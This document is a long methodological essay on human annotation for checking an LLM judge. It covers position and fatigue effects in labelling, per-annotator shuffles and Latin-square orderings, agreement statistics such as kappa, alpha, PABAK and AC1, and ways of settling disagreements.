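In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied how an item's position, rather than its neighbours, affects its label. They analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people, who marked tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The tweets came in random batches of 50, each labelled by about 15 people. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to receive the hate-speech label, and 4.5 points less likely to receive the offensive-language label.

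Beck and colleagues could not establish the cause because everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. Each tweet always had the same position and the same predecessor, so any comparison between positions was also a comparison between different tweets. If the order had varied between annotators, the researchers could have compared the labels a tweet received early in the batch with those it received late. They could also have tested for contrast by comparing its labels after a vile tweet with its labels after a harmless one.

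The researchers think fatigue or boredom may be responsible. They tested five screen layouts that involved about the same amount of work, and the differences between layouts did not match what they expected from the influence of earlier items. This evidence is indirect, and they present it cautiously.

The shared order also makes the trend itself less certain. Only 60 different tweets appeared in each position, and the later ones may have been milder by chance. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 unrelated labels would give, but 15 labels of the same tweet are closely related. If any two people's labels of a tweet correlate at 0.4, for example, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of

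$$\sqrt{1 + 14 \times 0.4} \approx 2.6.$$

With that correction, the trend for offensive language would only just be significant, and the trend for hate speech would not be.

In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li examined records from Canvas, a system universities use to collect and grade students' work. Their main sample contained about 10 million grades given by people. Work graded 51st to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces.

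Canvas lists students by surname. More than 40% of grading sequences followed that order closely, and about 20% were almost unrelated to it. Scores also fell over the course of the nearly unrelated sequences, so differences between students with early and late surnames cannot explain the trend. Pei and colleagues call these sequences "quasi-random", but the graders chose the order themselves and may have left the weakest work until last.

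The comparison between alphabetical and reverse-alphabetical grading is more convincing, because a difference in ability between students early and late in the alphabet would not reverse with the grading order. According to UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), students with surnames from A to E received 0.3 points more out of 100 under alphabetical grading than under random grading, while students late in the alphabet received 0.3 points less. The gap reversed for the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A.

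An audit can have the same problem if its file is sorted by model name. If annotators become stricter as they work, the last model in the file will look worse than it is.

Pei and colleagues suspect fatigue. They found that students whose work was graded later in the sequence were more likely to ask for a new grade, even after controlling for the score. These requests are an imperfect measure of grading quality, though, because later comments were also more negative and less polite, which could itself prompt requests.

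Annotators do not always become stricter. The tweet annotators applied fewer negative labels as they went on. In an experiment in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, people's ratings of randomly ordered short stories became more positive over two weeks. A team therefore cannot apply a standard correction for position.

Reference outcomes can help distinguish fatigue from a change of standard, as in breast-cancer screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the two-hundredth case without a break of at least 20 minutes, but their cancer detection rate did not fall.

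The experts raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they had come to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling someone. If fatigue had been the main cause, they should have missed more cancers, but they did not. Their average time per case also fell from 74 to 55 seconds. After a break, the recall rate partly returned to its earlier level.

In part of the data, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and the recall rate fell for both, so differences between the women in early and late positions could not explain the fall. Beck and colleagues had no such comparison for their tweets.

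A change of standard can still cause missed cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancer detections fell by 5%. They suggest the Norwegian readers may have started from a different threshold, at which becoming more reluctant to recall women leads to a larger drop in detections. Similarly, if Tom marks fewer answers "incorrect" late in the session, he may be making fewer unjustified objections, missing more errors, or both.

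### How large the effects are

Order effects are usually smaller than the other errors in a set of labels. In the Chinese essay data, the common difference of 0.59 points is close to the 0.56-point standard deviation of raters' general severity. Both are much smaller than the roughly three points of variation in individual scores that neither the essay nor the rater's severity explained. For the tweets, earlier work by the same team found that splitting the two questions across two screens changed the rates by five to seven points, which is more than a shift of 50 positions in the order changed them.

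If the rate of "incorrect" labels in the chatbot audit fell as fast as the rate of offensive-language labels, and kept falling through all 100 positions, it would end about nine points lower. The average rate over the whole set would be about 4.5 points lower than if the annotators had kept their initial standard. This difference is comparable to the four-point effect of one strict annotator and smaller than the 6.4-point sampling margin on the judge's match rate. The actual effect is probably smaller, because annotators have less room to change their standard for a wrong date than for an insult.

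Neighbouring items affect an overall rate less than they affect individual labels, because a random order places some answers after good ones and others after bad ones. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues expected little effect on their rankings of translation systems, but they warned that the scores of individual translations remained biased. A published list of faulty items can be biased in the same way.

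Order seems to matter least when the right answer is clear. The screening experts found as many cancers late in a session as early on. In the Canvas data, the surname gap was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in engineering and medicine, where grading probably requires less judgment. None of these studies covered fact-checking of chatbot answers, but order effects there are probably weak for plain factual errors and stronger for borderline cases such as the Nile.

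Order also affects LLM judges that grade many items in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models and found that earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The change was roughly twice as large when the model was uncertain about an item. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item.

Borderline items strongly affect an audit of a judge, because many of the mismatches between the judge and the annotators are likely to be borderline. If presentation order changes the final labels of two such items, the judge's measured accuracy falls from 88% to 86% when both changes create mismatches, or rises to 90% when both remove them.

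## Giving each annotator a separate shuffle of the same items

Suppose Rosa, Tom and Ines all judge the items in the same order, with the Nile answer 90th. If people become more lenient late in a session, all three will tend to accept the rounding, and their unanimous "correct" will look like strong evidence. With a separate random order for each person, the answer might come 90th for Rosa, 12th for Tom and 47th for Ines, so only Rosa would judge it late.

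### Why averaging removes some errors and keeps others

A simple model splits each label into four parts:

$$Y_{ij} = v_i + s_j + f(p_{ij}) + e_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label for item $i$. The item's value $v_i$ is the average label it would get if order had no influence. The annotator's severity is $s_j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the position in which that annotator saw the item. The function $f$ gives the effect of each position relative to the average effect over the session, and $e_{ij}$ is random noise. For the chatbot audit, "incorrect" counts as 1 and "correct" as 0, so $f$ is the change in the chance of an "incorrect" label.

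Under a shared order, item $i$ has the same position $p_i$ for everyone, and the average of $k$ annotators' labels is

$$\bar{Y}_i = v_i + \bar{s} + f(p_i) + \bar{e}_i.$$

The noise $\bar{e}_i$ shrinks as more annotators join, but $f(p_i)$ stays the same size whether there are three annotators or three hundred. With independent shuffles, the average contains a different term:

$$\bar{Y}_i = v_i + \bar{s} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(p_{ij}) + \bar{e}_i.$$

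The positions are now separate random draws, so their effects partly cancel. If $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of $f$ across positions, the remaining error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_f/\sqrt{k}$.

One annotator in the study of annoying phrasing raised their rate of "annoying" labels by 4.4 percentage points between two batches. Suppose the chatbot annotators' rate of "incorrect" labels rises by the same amount, but steadily over 100 items. The position effect then runs from −2.2 points at the start to +2.2 at the end, with a standard deviation of $4.4/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.27$. If all the annotators see the items in the same order, that error stays in the average labels however many people take part. Independent shuffles with three annotators reduce it to $1.27/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.7$ points. A sudden jump of 4.4 points halfway through would cause a larger error, 2.2 points on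 every item, which three shuffles would reduce to about 1.3.

The previous item can also influence an annotator's label. Under a shared order, the Nile answer follows the same answer for every annotator. With independent shuffles of 100 items, two annotators see it after the same answer only about 1% of the time. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate order for each worker for this reason.

These errors are small next to ordinary noise. If an annotator mislabels 10% of items at random, the noise in one label has a standard deviation of 30 points, and averaging three labels only reduces it to 17. On a single item, nobody would notice the difference between an error of 1.27 points and one of 0.7. Separate shuffles are worthwhile mainly because they take almost no extra work and because order can matter more for borderline items or tired annotators.

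For example, suppose each annotator misses 10% of the incorrect answers in the first 75 positions and 30% in the last 25. Under a shared order, a majority vote of three misses 2.8% of the incorrect answers in the early positions and 21.6% in the late ones. If the audit has 20 incorrect answers, the vote misses about 0.9 of them when two fall in the last quarter and about 2.1 when eight do. With independent shuffles, each annotator misses 15% overall, but they mostly miss different answers. The vote then misses about 1.2 on average, slightly fewer than the 1.5 under a shared order, and the number missed depends less on where a single shuffle places the incorrect answers.

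A shared order also raises agreement. Across items, the correlation between two annotators' labels is

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_f^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2} \;\text{ under a shared order, and }\; \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2} \;\text{ with independent shuffles.}$$

If real differences between items account for 50% of the variance in scores, position in the order for 10% and noise for 40%, the correlation between two annotators is 0.6 under a shared order and 0.5 with separate shuffles. The extra 0.1 comes from errors that the annotators share.

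### Drawing and recording the orders

The team starts from the frozen item list and assigns and records a separate seed for each annotator. The standard method is the Fisher–Yates shuffle. The computer picks one of the 100 items at random and swaps it into the last position, then picks one of the other 99 and swaps it into the position before that, and so on. This makes every order equally likely. Most programming languages have a built-in function for this, which is safer than writing a new one. A common mistake is to pick from all the positions at every step, which makes some orders more likely than others. With three items, for example, there are 27 equally likely series of picks but only six possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by six.

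The team can instead sort the items by hash, as Wang and colleagues did. It can calculate each hash from the seed, the word "order", the annotator's code and the item's identifier. The annotator's code is needed to give each annotator a different order. If the team reuses the hashes that selected the sample, everyone will see the items in the same order.

A similar mistake is to shuffle the file once and send it to everybody. This separates items from the same model or topic, but every annotator still sees the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues describe using a single shuffle as normal practice in crowdsourcing. Comparing the first five items in each annotator's sequence before work begins will reveal a shared order.

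If the work takes several sittings, the team should shuffle the whole list for each annotator and then divide it into sittings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, annotators received 1,000 texts in four batches of 250, in random orders. If the batches were the same for everyone, the last batch was the final quarter of every annotator's work. Shuffling within batches would then remove only a sixteenth of the variance caused by a steady trend over the whole project, because the rest lies between batches. It would still deal with fatigue that starts afresh in each batch and with the influence of neighbouring texts.

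Practice items need their own shuffle because they come before the audit. Shuffling them separately also lets the team add a practice item without changing the audit order. After shuffling the audit items, the team can add hidden repeats, for instance by copying ten items from the first third of a sequence into random places in the last third. It can spread out ten seeded items by putting one at a random place in each tenth of the sequence.

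The label file should record when and in what position each annotator actually saw each item, because skipped items and software failures can change the planned order. Positions can also be used to check an annotator's impressions. One annotator in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* felt that the phrasing grew more annoying with repetition, but their rate of "annoying" labels in successive fifths of the sequence was 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8%, with no lasting rise after the first fifth.

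In a small audit, this check can find only large trends. With three annotators, 100 items and random errors on 10% of labels, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 20 percentage points in the rate of "incorrect" labels from the first position to the last.

### Other designs for two or three annotators

With only two or three annotators, random shuffles may happen to put the same item late in everyone's order. A team can prevent this by arranging the orders deliberately.

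A study with two annotators can draw one random order and give the second annotator its reverse. With 100 items, an item in position 10 for Rosa is in position 91 for Tom, and the two positions always add up to 101. If both annotators drift at the same steady rate, their errors cancel exactly on every item. In the 4.4-point example, two independent shuffles would leave a typical error of 0.9 points.

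Reversal works less well when the trend is not a straight line. Suppose both annotators are five points too strict on their first ten items while they settle on a standard. The ten items at each end of the list come early for one annotator, so the average labels for those items are 2.5 points too strict, while the items in the middle are unaffected. Reversal also fails if the annotators drift in opposite directions. If Rosa becomes stricter by 4.4 points and Tom becomes more lenient by 4.4, their errors on each item are in the same direction and do not cancel.

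For three annotators, a *Latin square* is more suitable. This is a grid in which every entry appears once in each row and once in each column. The team splits the items at random into three blocks, A, B and C, and rotates them:

| Annotator | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | A | B | C |
| Tom | B | C | A |
| Ines | C | A | B |

Each block comes early for one person, in the middle for another and late for the third. If the annotators have the same trend, every block therefore gets the same average position effect, whatever the shape of the trend. Only differences between positions within a third remain, and a separate shuffle of each block for each annotator reduces those too. (With 100 items, one block has 34.)

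The next table compares the designs for three annotators who all drift steadily by 4.4 points.

| Design | Typical error on an item (standard deviation) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared order | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Independent shuffles | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Two reversed orders and one independent shuffle | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Rotated blocks, same order within each block | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Rotated blocks, separate shuffles within each block | 0.2 | 0.7 |

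The advantage of the more elaborate designs depends on the annotators drifting in the same way. If only Rosa drifts, every design in the table leaves a typical error of 0.4 points, because nobody else's labels contain an error that could offset hers. Independent shuffles are a sensible default because they require no assumption about the trend and are easier to implement correctly. Rotated blocks are worth the extra work when the team will publish a verdict on each item.

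A team that wants to compare groups of items can also balance each block. If the audit contains 50 answers from each of two models, every block of 20 positions can hold ten from each, in random order. This prevents one model's answers from bunching near the end, but the benefit is small. With a 4.4-point trend, a file sorted by model would distort the comparison between the models by 2.2 points. A single random order shared by all three annotators would typically distort it by only 0.25 points, and independent shuffles would reduce this to 0.15, so even one shared random order removes most of the distortion. An annotator who notices that the blocks are balanced may also start to guess what comes next.

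### What shuffling leaves in place

Shuffling cannot correct a change in the overall rate of "incorrect" labels. Each annotator labels one item at each of the 100 positions, so in the model the position effects add up to the same total in any order. If all three annotators become steadily more lenient until their rate falls by 4.4 points, the average rate will be about 2.2 points lower than if they had kept their initial standard. The recorded positions can reveal a large trend, and reference items can show whether the early or the late labels are closer to the agreed standard.

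Drift distorts comparisons between groups much less, but it can still matter if the batches have different mixes of items. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the second batch contained 40% of the items from 2019 papers and 61% of the main sample from 2026. A rise of 4.4 points between batches would therefore add about 0.9 points to the difference between the two years. That is too small to matter here, since the annotator whose rate rose labelled 10.1% of the main 2026 sample "annoying" and none of the 2019 items, but it could mislead an audit looking for a difference of one or two points.

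The mix of items can also affect labels, whatever order the items are in. People may widen a category when its members become rare, so the researchers kept some 2019 papers in the second batch. Rosa might likewise become stricter in a set with almost no incorrect answers, and shuffling would not change that mix.

When people work can also affect their labels. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) report that the time of day, the day of the week and fatigue affected how crowdworkers labelled search results for Microsoft Bing. If Tom works late at night, a random order keeps the mistakes he makes when tired from concentrating on one kind of answer, but it doesn't reduce their number. He needs shorter sessions and breaks to make fewer mistakes.

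Separate shuffles also lower agreement, because errors caused by item order are no longer the same for every annotator. The lower figure is less misleading, but a team under pressure to report high agreement has an incentive to use a shared order. Readers therefore need to know whether annotators shared an order before comparing agreement coefficients across audits.

### Items that need their context

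Some items make sense only in sequence. An annotator cannot judge the fifth message of a conversation without the first four, or use scattered paragraphs to decide whether a translator used a technical term consistently. In these cases, the team should shuffle whole conversations or documents and keep the order inside each one. Neighbouring messages will still affect each other's labels, and adding annotators will not remove this effect because everyone sees the messages in the same order.

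Several answers to the same question are a different case, because an annotator can judge each one alone but may judge it better with the others in view. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this with professional translators who marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored them from 0 to 100. The annotators saw between one and four translations of the same document on a screen. With three, they took 53.7 seconds per passage, compared with 77.8 with one, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. They also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage compared with 1.9, so a team that wants to find every error should check that annotators don't miss more of them when they see several answers together.

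Showing translations together creates a new order effect, because the other translations on the screen can affect each one's score. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. This is small compared with the differences between most of the translation systems, whose average scores ranged from 64.5 to 83.2 in the three-translation version. Zouhar and colleagues also chose at random which translations shared a screen, so that no system's translations always appeared beside the strongest ones, and shuffled their positions.

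In the chatbot audit, each answer comes with its question and can be judged on its own. If the sample held three answers to one question, showing them together would save each annotator from looking up the same fact three times. The team would then shuffle both the questions and the answers within each question separately for each annotator.

### The case for a shared order

Zhang and Ma (2026) checked an LLM judge in *MEMARENA*, a benchmark for AI assistants that answer questions about a user's past conversations. A server showed three annotators the same 500 answers in the same order. It saved each label as soon as an annotator entered it, and nobody could see another person's label before submitting their own. This kept the annotators from copying one another, but the order could still influence all three in the same way.

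Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for three or more annotators, was 0.648 when they judged answers as correct or incorrect and 0.423 when they sorted responses to questions about private information into five categories, such as refusing or revealing a fact. The shared order probably did little to inflate the 0.648. If about half of the labels were "correct", the share of "correct" labels would have to rise or fall steadily by about 39 percentage points from the first item to the last to raise agreement by 0.05. The trends in the studies of tweets and mammograms were far smaller. But Zhang and Ma cannot test this with their labels, because each item had only one position. Sayyad and colleagues gave their three annotators the customer-service recordings in different random orders so that fatigue would not affect the same recordings for everyone.

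The best argument for a shared order is that annotators sometimes stop early. Suppose the three annotators each label only 60 of the 100 items before the deadline. Under a shared order, the team has 60 items with three labels each. With independent shuffles, it can expect about 22 items with three labels, 43 with two, 29 with one and 6 with none, so most of the set can't have a three-way majority vote. If the shared order is random, the 60 finished items are also a random sample of the original 100.

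A team that expects this problem can compromise by giving everyone the same blocks of 20 items in the same order, but shuffling the items within each block separately for each annotator. If each person stops after 60 items, they will all have labelled the same three blocks. Items still have different neighbours for different annotators, but annotators still share almost all of any steady trend over the whole session, as with the Estonian batches.

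In the model, a shared order doesn't make comparisons between annotators any fairer once everyone has finished, because each annotator's total then includes every item and every position. Order matters more for a test on a few reference items, where one person might get the hard ones while tired. Giving each reference item a fixed position and shuffling the audit items around them would solve this without giving everyone the same sequence.

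### Letting annotators change earlier labels

Many annotation tools do not let people return to an item after submitting it. Zouhar and colleagues let their translators go back and change earlier scores, which is useful when someone discovers a new kind of error halfway through. They present this, together with shuffling the documents, as a way to avoid order bias. They did not test the same interface with revisions blocked, so the effect of allowing revisions is unknown.

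Letting annotators revise earlier labels could help most while their standards are still settling. Suppose Tom decides at item 60 to accept figures that are off by at most 1%. His first 59 labels may follow a looser rule, and he can recheck and change them only if the interface lets him go back. Separate shuffles would only spread the inconsistency over different items for different annotators.

However, annotators who go back to change labels are likely to return to the items they remember, which tend to be the striking ones. If Tom corrects his labels for five memorable answers and forgets twenty dull ones, his labels will mix two rules. Going back also undermines hidden repeats, since he can look up his earlier label and copy it. And if the software overwrites the first label, the team loses the evidence it needs to measure order effects.

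A team can keep most of the benefit by separating labelling from revision. Annotators label every item once and flag those they are unsure about. They then review the flagged items and a random selection of the others in a new shuffled order, still without seeing the judge's verdicts or one another's labels. The team records both labels and when each was given. It decides before the audit starts that the revised labels will count towards the result, and uses the first labels to study position and consistency.

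## Computing agreement and settling disagreements on few items

Rosa, Tom and Ines have now labelled all 100 chatbot answers. The team has to work out how often the three agreed, check whether one was stricter than the others, and settle on a final label wherever they differ.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose Rosa's and Tom's labels compare as follows.

| | Tom: incorrect | Tom: correct | Total |
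|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa: incorrect | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Rosa: correct | 3 | 75 | 78 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 90 answers, so their *raw agreement*, $P_o$, is 0.90. Some of that is luck. Rosa marked 22% of the answers incorrect and Tom 18%. If each had scattered those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 answers:

$$P_e = 0.22 \times 0.18 + 0.78 \times 0.82 = 0.679.$$

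*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.679}{1 - 0.679} \approx 0.69.$$

Kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as on the annotators. For the literature review *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a researcher and a language model agreed on whether to include 48 of 53 papers. Their agreement rate of 90.6% was almost the same as Rosa and Tom's, but kappa was 0.78 because the labels were more evenly split, which lowered the agreement expected by chance to 57%. Kappas from audits with different shares of faulty items are therefore hard to compare.

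*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if someone pooled all the labels and dealt them out again at random. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing private details from documents, gives the terms for two possible labels:

$$D_o = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i\,y_i}{x_i + y_i - 1}, \qquad D_e = \frac{2xy}{n(n-1)}.$$

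Here $n$ is the total number of labels, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the numbers of each kind of label on item $i$, and $x$ and $y$ are the corresponding totals over the whole set. Rosa and Tom produced 200 labels, 40 of them "incorrect", and disagreed on ten answers. That gives $D_o = 0.100$, $D_e = 0.322$ and α = 0.689.

When two annotators label everything, alpha and kappa are similar but not identical (kappa is 0.688 here), because alpha pools the two annotators' labels and corrects for small samples. James (2026) calls them equivalent in this case in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Alpha's practical advantage is that it also works with three or more annotators, with missing labels and with rating scales, where it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

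### How uncertain a kappa from 100 items is

A *bootstrap* shows how much the kappa of 0.69 depends on these particular answers. A program draws 100 answers at random from the 100, each with both of its labels, and puts each one back before drawing the next, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. The program recalculates kappa, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

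For this table, the interval is about 0.49 to 0.85, which spans "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, still widely quoted in papers. A team that reports "substantial agreement (κ = 0.69)" without the interval overstates what 100 items can show.

Labelling more items narrows the interval around alpha, but slowly. Three annotators labelled 500 items for *SPOT* (2025), a collection of French online conversations. Alpha was 0.80, with a bootstrap interval from 0.75 to 0.86. The interval is still about 0.11 wide, even with five times as many items and an extra annotator.

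The bootstrap resamples answers and leaves the annotators fixed. Its interval describes how agreement might vary if Rosa and Tom labelled another 100 answers, so agreement between two different annotators could easily fall outside it.

### When nearly all the labels are the same

Chance correction breaks down when one label dominates. Wang and colleagues had two annotators review each of 150 benchmark items, and the two agreed on 149. On the remaining item, one annotator found a fault and the other did not. Treat each review as a single label, "pass" or "fail", so that there are 300 labels and only one "fail". The disputed item contributes 1 to the sum in $D_o$, and all the others contribute nothing:

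$$D_o = \frac{2}{300}, \qquad D_e = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 299}{300 \times 299} = \frac{2}{300}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Alpha is exactly 0, the value expected from random labelling, although the annotators agreed on 99.3% of the items. It would still be 0 if the lone "fail" were one label among 10,000 items. The result depends on a single label, since alpha would have been 1 if the second annotator had noticed the same fault, and undefined (zero divided by zero) if neither had.

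A bootstrap makes this worse. More than a third of the resamples leave out the disputed item, so their alpha is undefined. In the rest, alpha is 0 or very slightly below, so the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0 and looks extremely precise.

If one annotator passes every item, observed and expected agreement both equal the other annotator's pass rate, so kappa is 0 however many items the other annotator fails. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms from AI through social media posts. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked the output of an automated annotation pipeline agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067.

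Such a kappa carries some information and is not just an artefact. The last two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 92% agreement. The experts agreed that most annotations were correct but hardly agreed on which ones were wrong.

### What to report instead

Several papers replace kappa with *PABAK*, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, used it because its annotators accepted nearly all the translations they checked. With $k$ possible labels, the formula is

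$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{kP_o - 1}{k - 1}.$$

For two labels, PABAK is $2P_o - 1$, which only rescales raw agreement and adds no information. Another alternative, *Gwet's AC1*, keeps the form of kappa but sets expected agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the overall share of one of the two labels. When one label dominates, expected agreement is close to zero, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. For the 150 reviewed items, PABAK is 0.987 and AC1 is 0.993.

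PABAK and AC1 can both be high even when annotators aren't reading the items. If two people each pass 95% of items at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them on average. That gives a kappa of about 0, a PABAK of 0.81 and an AC1 of 0.90. On Landis and Koch's scale, these PABAK and AC1 values both count as "almost perfect".

The table of counts is more useful than any coefficient, because readers can use it to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. If there is room for only two numbers, the team can report raw agreement and agreement on the rare label. For example, at least one of Rosa and Tom marked 25 answers incorrect, and both marked 15 of those incorrect.

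*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi et al., 2026) reports a study in which 46 paid annotators graded search results, partly by judging whether a document fully resolved the query. They said yes only 11.8% of the time. Raw agreement on this question was about 88%, but kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, so a reader's impression of agreement would depend heavily on which of the two they saw. The rates at which a second annotator gave the same answer for the same document are much easier to interpret. They were only about 48% when one annotator said yes and about 93% when one said no.

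Wang and colleagues sensibly reported raw agreement, but with only one "fail" in 300 reviews, no statistic can show that the annotators would recognise a fault if they saw one. Adding ten items with known faults would have provided some evidence.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Annotators who share a mistaken rule or an outdated source will agree on wrong labels. Agreement coefficients cannot detect this because they only compare the annotators' labels with one another.

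Calibrated annotators may also share an unwritten reading of the guidelines, so high agreement among them does not show that an outsider with the same guidelines would choose the same labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, avoided calibration because they wanted to compare people and language models that had exactly the same instructions. They labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies without discussing difficult cases. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues in which tailored guidelines could raise agreement within a research group while making labels differ more between groups.

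A quick check is to give the guidelines to someone who missed the calibration and have them label 20 or 30 of the items. If this person disagrees with the team much more than team members disagree with each other, the team is relying on something that isn't in the guidelines. Comparing labels with reference answers is still the only direct test of accuracy.

Disagreement can come from the text or the instructions rather than from the annotators. Nakamura and colleagues found that the texts that divided people also divided language models, and that clarifying vague instructions raised agreement. When two annotators split on an answer, a mismatch between the LLM judge and the final label is weak evidence against the judge, so the team can report the judge's match rate separately for unanimous and disputed answers.

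### Testing whether one annotator is stricter

Rosa marked 22 answers incorrect and Tom marked 18. The 90 answers on which they agreed contribute equally to both totals, so only the ten disagreements matter. If neither is stricter, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $a$ disagreements in the more common direction and $b$ in the other, the two-sided *p*-value is

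$$p = \frac{2}{2^{a+b}} \sum_{k=a}^{a+b} \binom{a+b}{k}$$

whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. Rosa was the stricter one seven times and Tom three times, which gives *p* = 0.34. A split that uneven is common by chance. With ten disagreements, it would take nine in one direction to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* applied this test to its annotators' labels. Two annotators each judged 45 items, deciding whether a coding agent's report contained enough evidence to answer a particular question about its work. An automated judge had labelled the same items. Where the first annotator and the judge differed in strictness, the judge was stricter on five items and more lenient on two:

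$$p = \frac{2\,(21 + 7 + 1)}{128} \approx 0.45.$$

The second annotator was clearly more lenient than the judge, which was stricter on all eleven items where the two disagreed ($p = 2/2^{11} \approx 0.001$). The first annotator and the judge disagreed on seven items, too few to tell whether either was more lenient.

These results don't establish that the second annotator was more lenient than the first. One annotator's result can be significant and the other's non-significant even if the two annotators hardly differ. The direct test is to count how often each was the more lenient on the 13 items where they disagreed with each other.

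The test also does not show who was right. The annotators commented that some reference answers required exact commands or line numbers that the question did not ask for. The judge may have been too strict because it followed those answers.

The paper then estimates how much the difference affects one of its findings, that an AI reader sometimes failed to use information a report contained in full. By the judge's labels, such cases made up 3.4% of the total gap between what readers learned from the reports and from the full records. Correcting for the leniency that both annotators shared raised this to 5.4%, and using the average of their individual rates raised it to 7.0%, about double the original share but still a small part of the gap.

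A lopsided split can also come from carelessness. Suppose 80 of the 100 chatbot answers are correct, and one annotator mislabels 10% of the answers at random. Compared with a perfect annotator, this person will reject about eight correct answers and accept about two incorrect ones. This looks like strictness, but it happens because there are more correct answers to mislabel. Written reasons or reference items can distinguish carelessness from strictness, because a strict annotator's extra objections follow a pattern.

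### Settling the disagreements

A majority vote is quick, and anyone with the labels can repeat it. With three annotators and two possible labels, it always gives an answer, but with more labels there may be no majority. Zhang and Ma found no majority on 14 of the 200 responses that their annotators sorted into five categories, and left those items out when comparing their LLM judge with the majority.

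Leaving out such items tends to inflate the judge's agreement rate, since they are probably among the hardest. In the audit of coding agents' reports, the automated judge matched the two annotators on 82% and 71% of all 45 items, but on 88% of the 32 items where the annotators agreed with each other. A team that has to leave items out can report bounds. If a judge matched 160 of 186 settled items (86%), its rate over all 200 would be between 80% and 87%.

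Another method is to have two people label everything and bring in a third only when they differ. If each person independently mislabels 10% of items, the final labels have the same 2.8% error rate as a full majority vote, but 100 items need about 218 labels instead of 300. The third annotator should judge the item before seeing the other two labels. Wang and colleagues brought in a third annotator for their one disputed item, and that annotator upheld the objection. This method supplies fewer labels for comparing annotators, and nobody rechecks an item on which the first two made the same mistake.

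Discussion lets annotators use evidence that a vote would leave out. If one annotator has found a reliable source that the other two missed, that annotator should win the argument despite being outnumbered. But a senior or more confident annotator can also win without better evidence, and another team could not repeat the conversation. Discussion works best when each annotator has already written down a label and a reason, and when someone records why the group chose the final label.

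Some audits don't need a single final label. For a larger check of 360 questions, *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* averaged the two annotators' scores, which preserved their differences. *SPOT* had three people label its items but used the first annotator's labels as the final ones. This is simple, but it makes the standard one person's judgement.

Whichever method the team chooses, it should calculate agreement from the labels people gave before adjudication, because these show how consistently people apply the guidelines on their own. After Rosa and Tom talk through their ten disagreements, they agree on all 100 answers, but they would also agree on all 100 if they had started with 40 disagreements. *RupeeBias* and *Move Fast and Mend Things* calculated agreement before any discussion, and Wang and colleagues kept their figure at 149 of 150 after the third annotator's ruling. The comparison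 with the LLM judge uses the final labels instead.

### Excluding an annotator

Sometimes an annotator's labels are so poor that the team wants to discard them. The danger is that the team notices poor labels mainly when they weaken the result it hoped for.

Schmidt and colleagues guarded against this by having annotators grade the results of two competing search systems without knowing which system had supplied which document. They tested whether a new metric or an established one more often favoured the system that the annotators preferred. In 185 comparisons, only one of the two metrics favoured the preferred system. It was the new metric in 134 of these (72.4%), compared with about 53% expected by chance.

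A separate team managed the annotators and could exclude someone only for reasons that involved neither metric, such as failing attention checks or agreeing poorly with others. Each attention check was an obviously irrelevant document, and if an annotator gave it credit, their whole review of that comparison was discarded. Both metrics also rated these documents irrelevant, so discarding a review could not favour either one.

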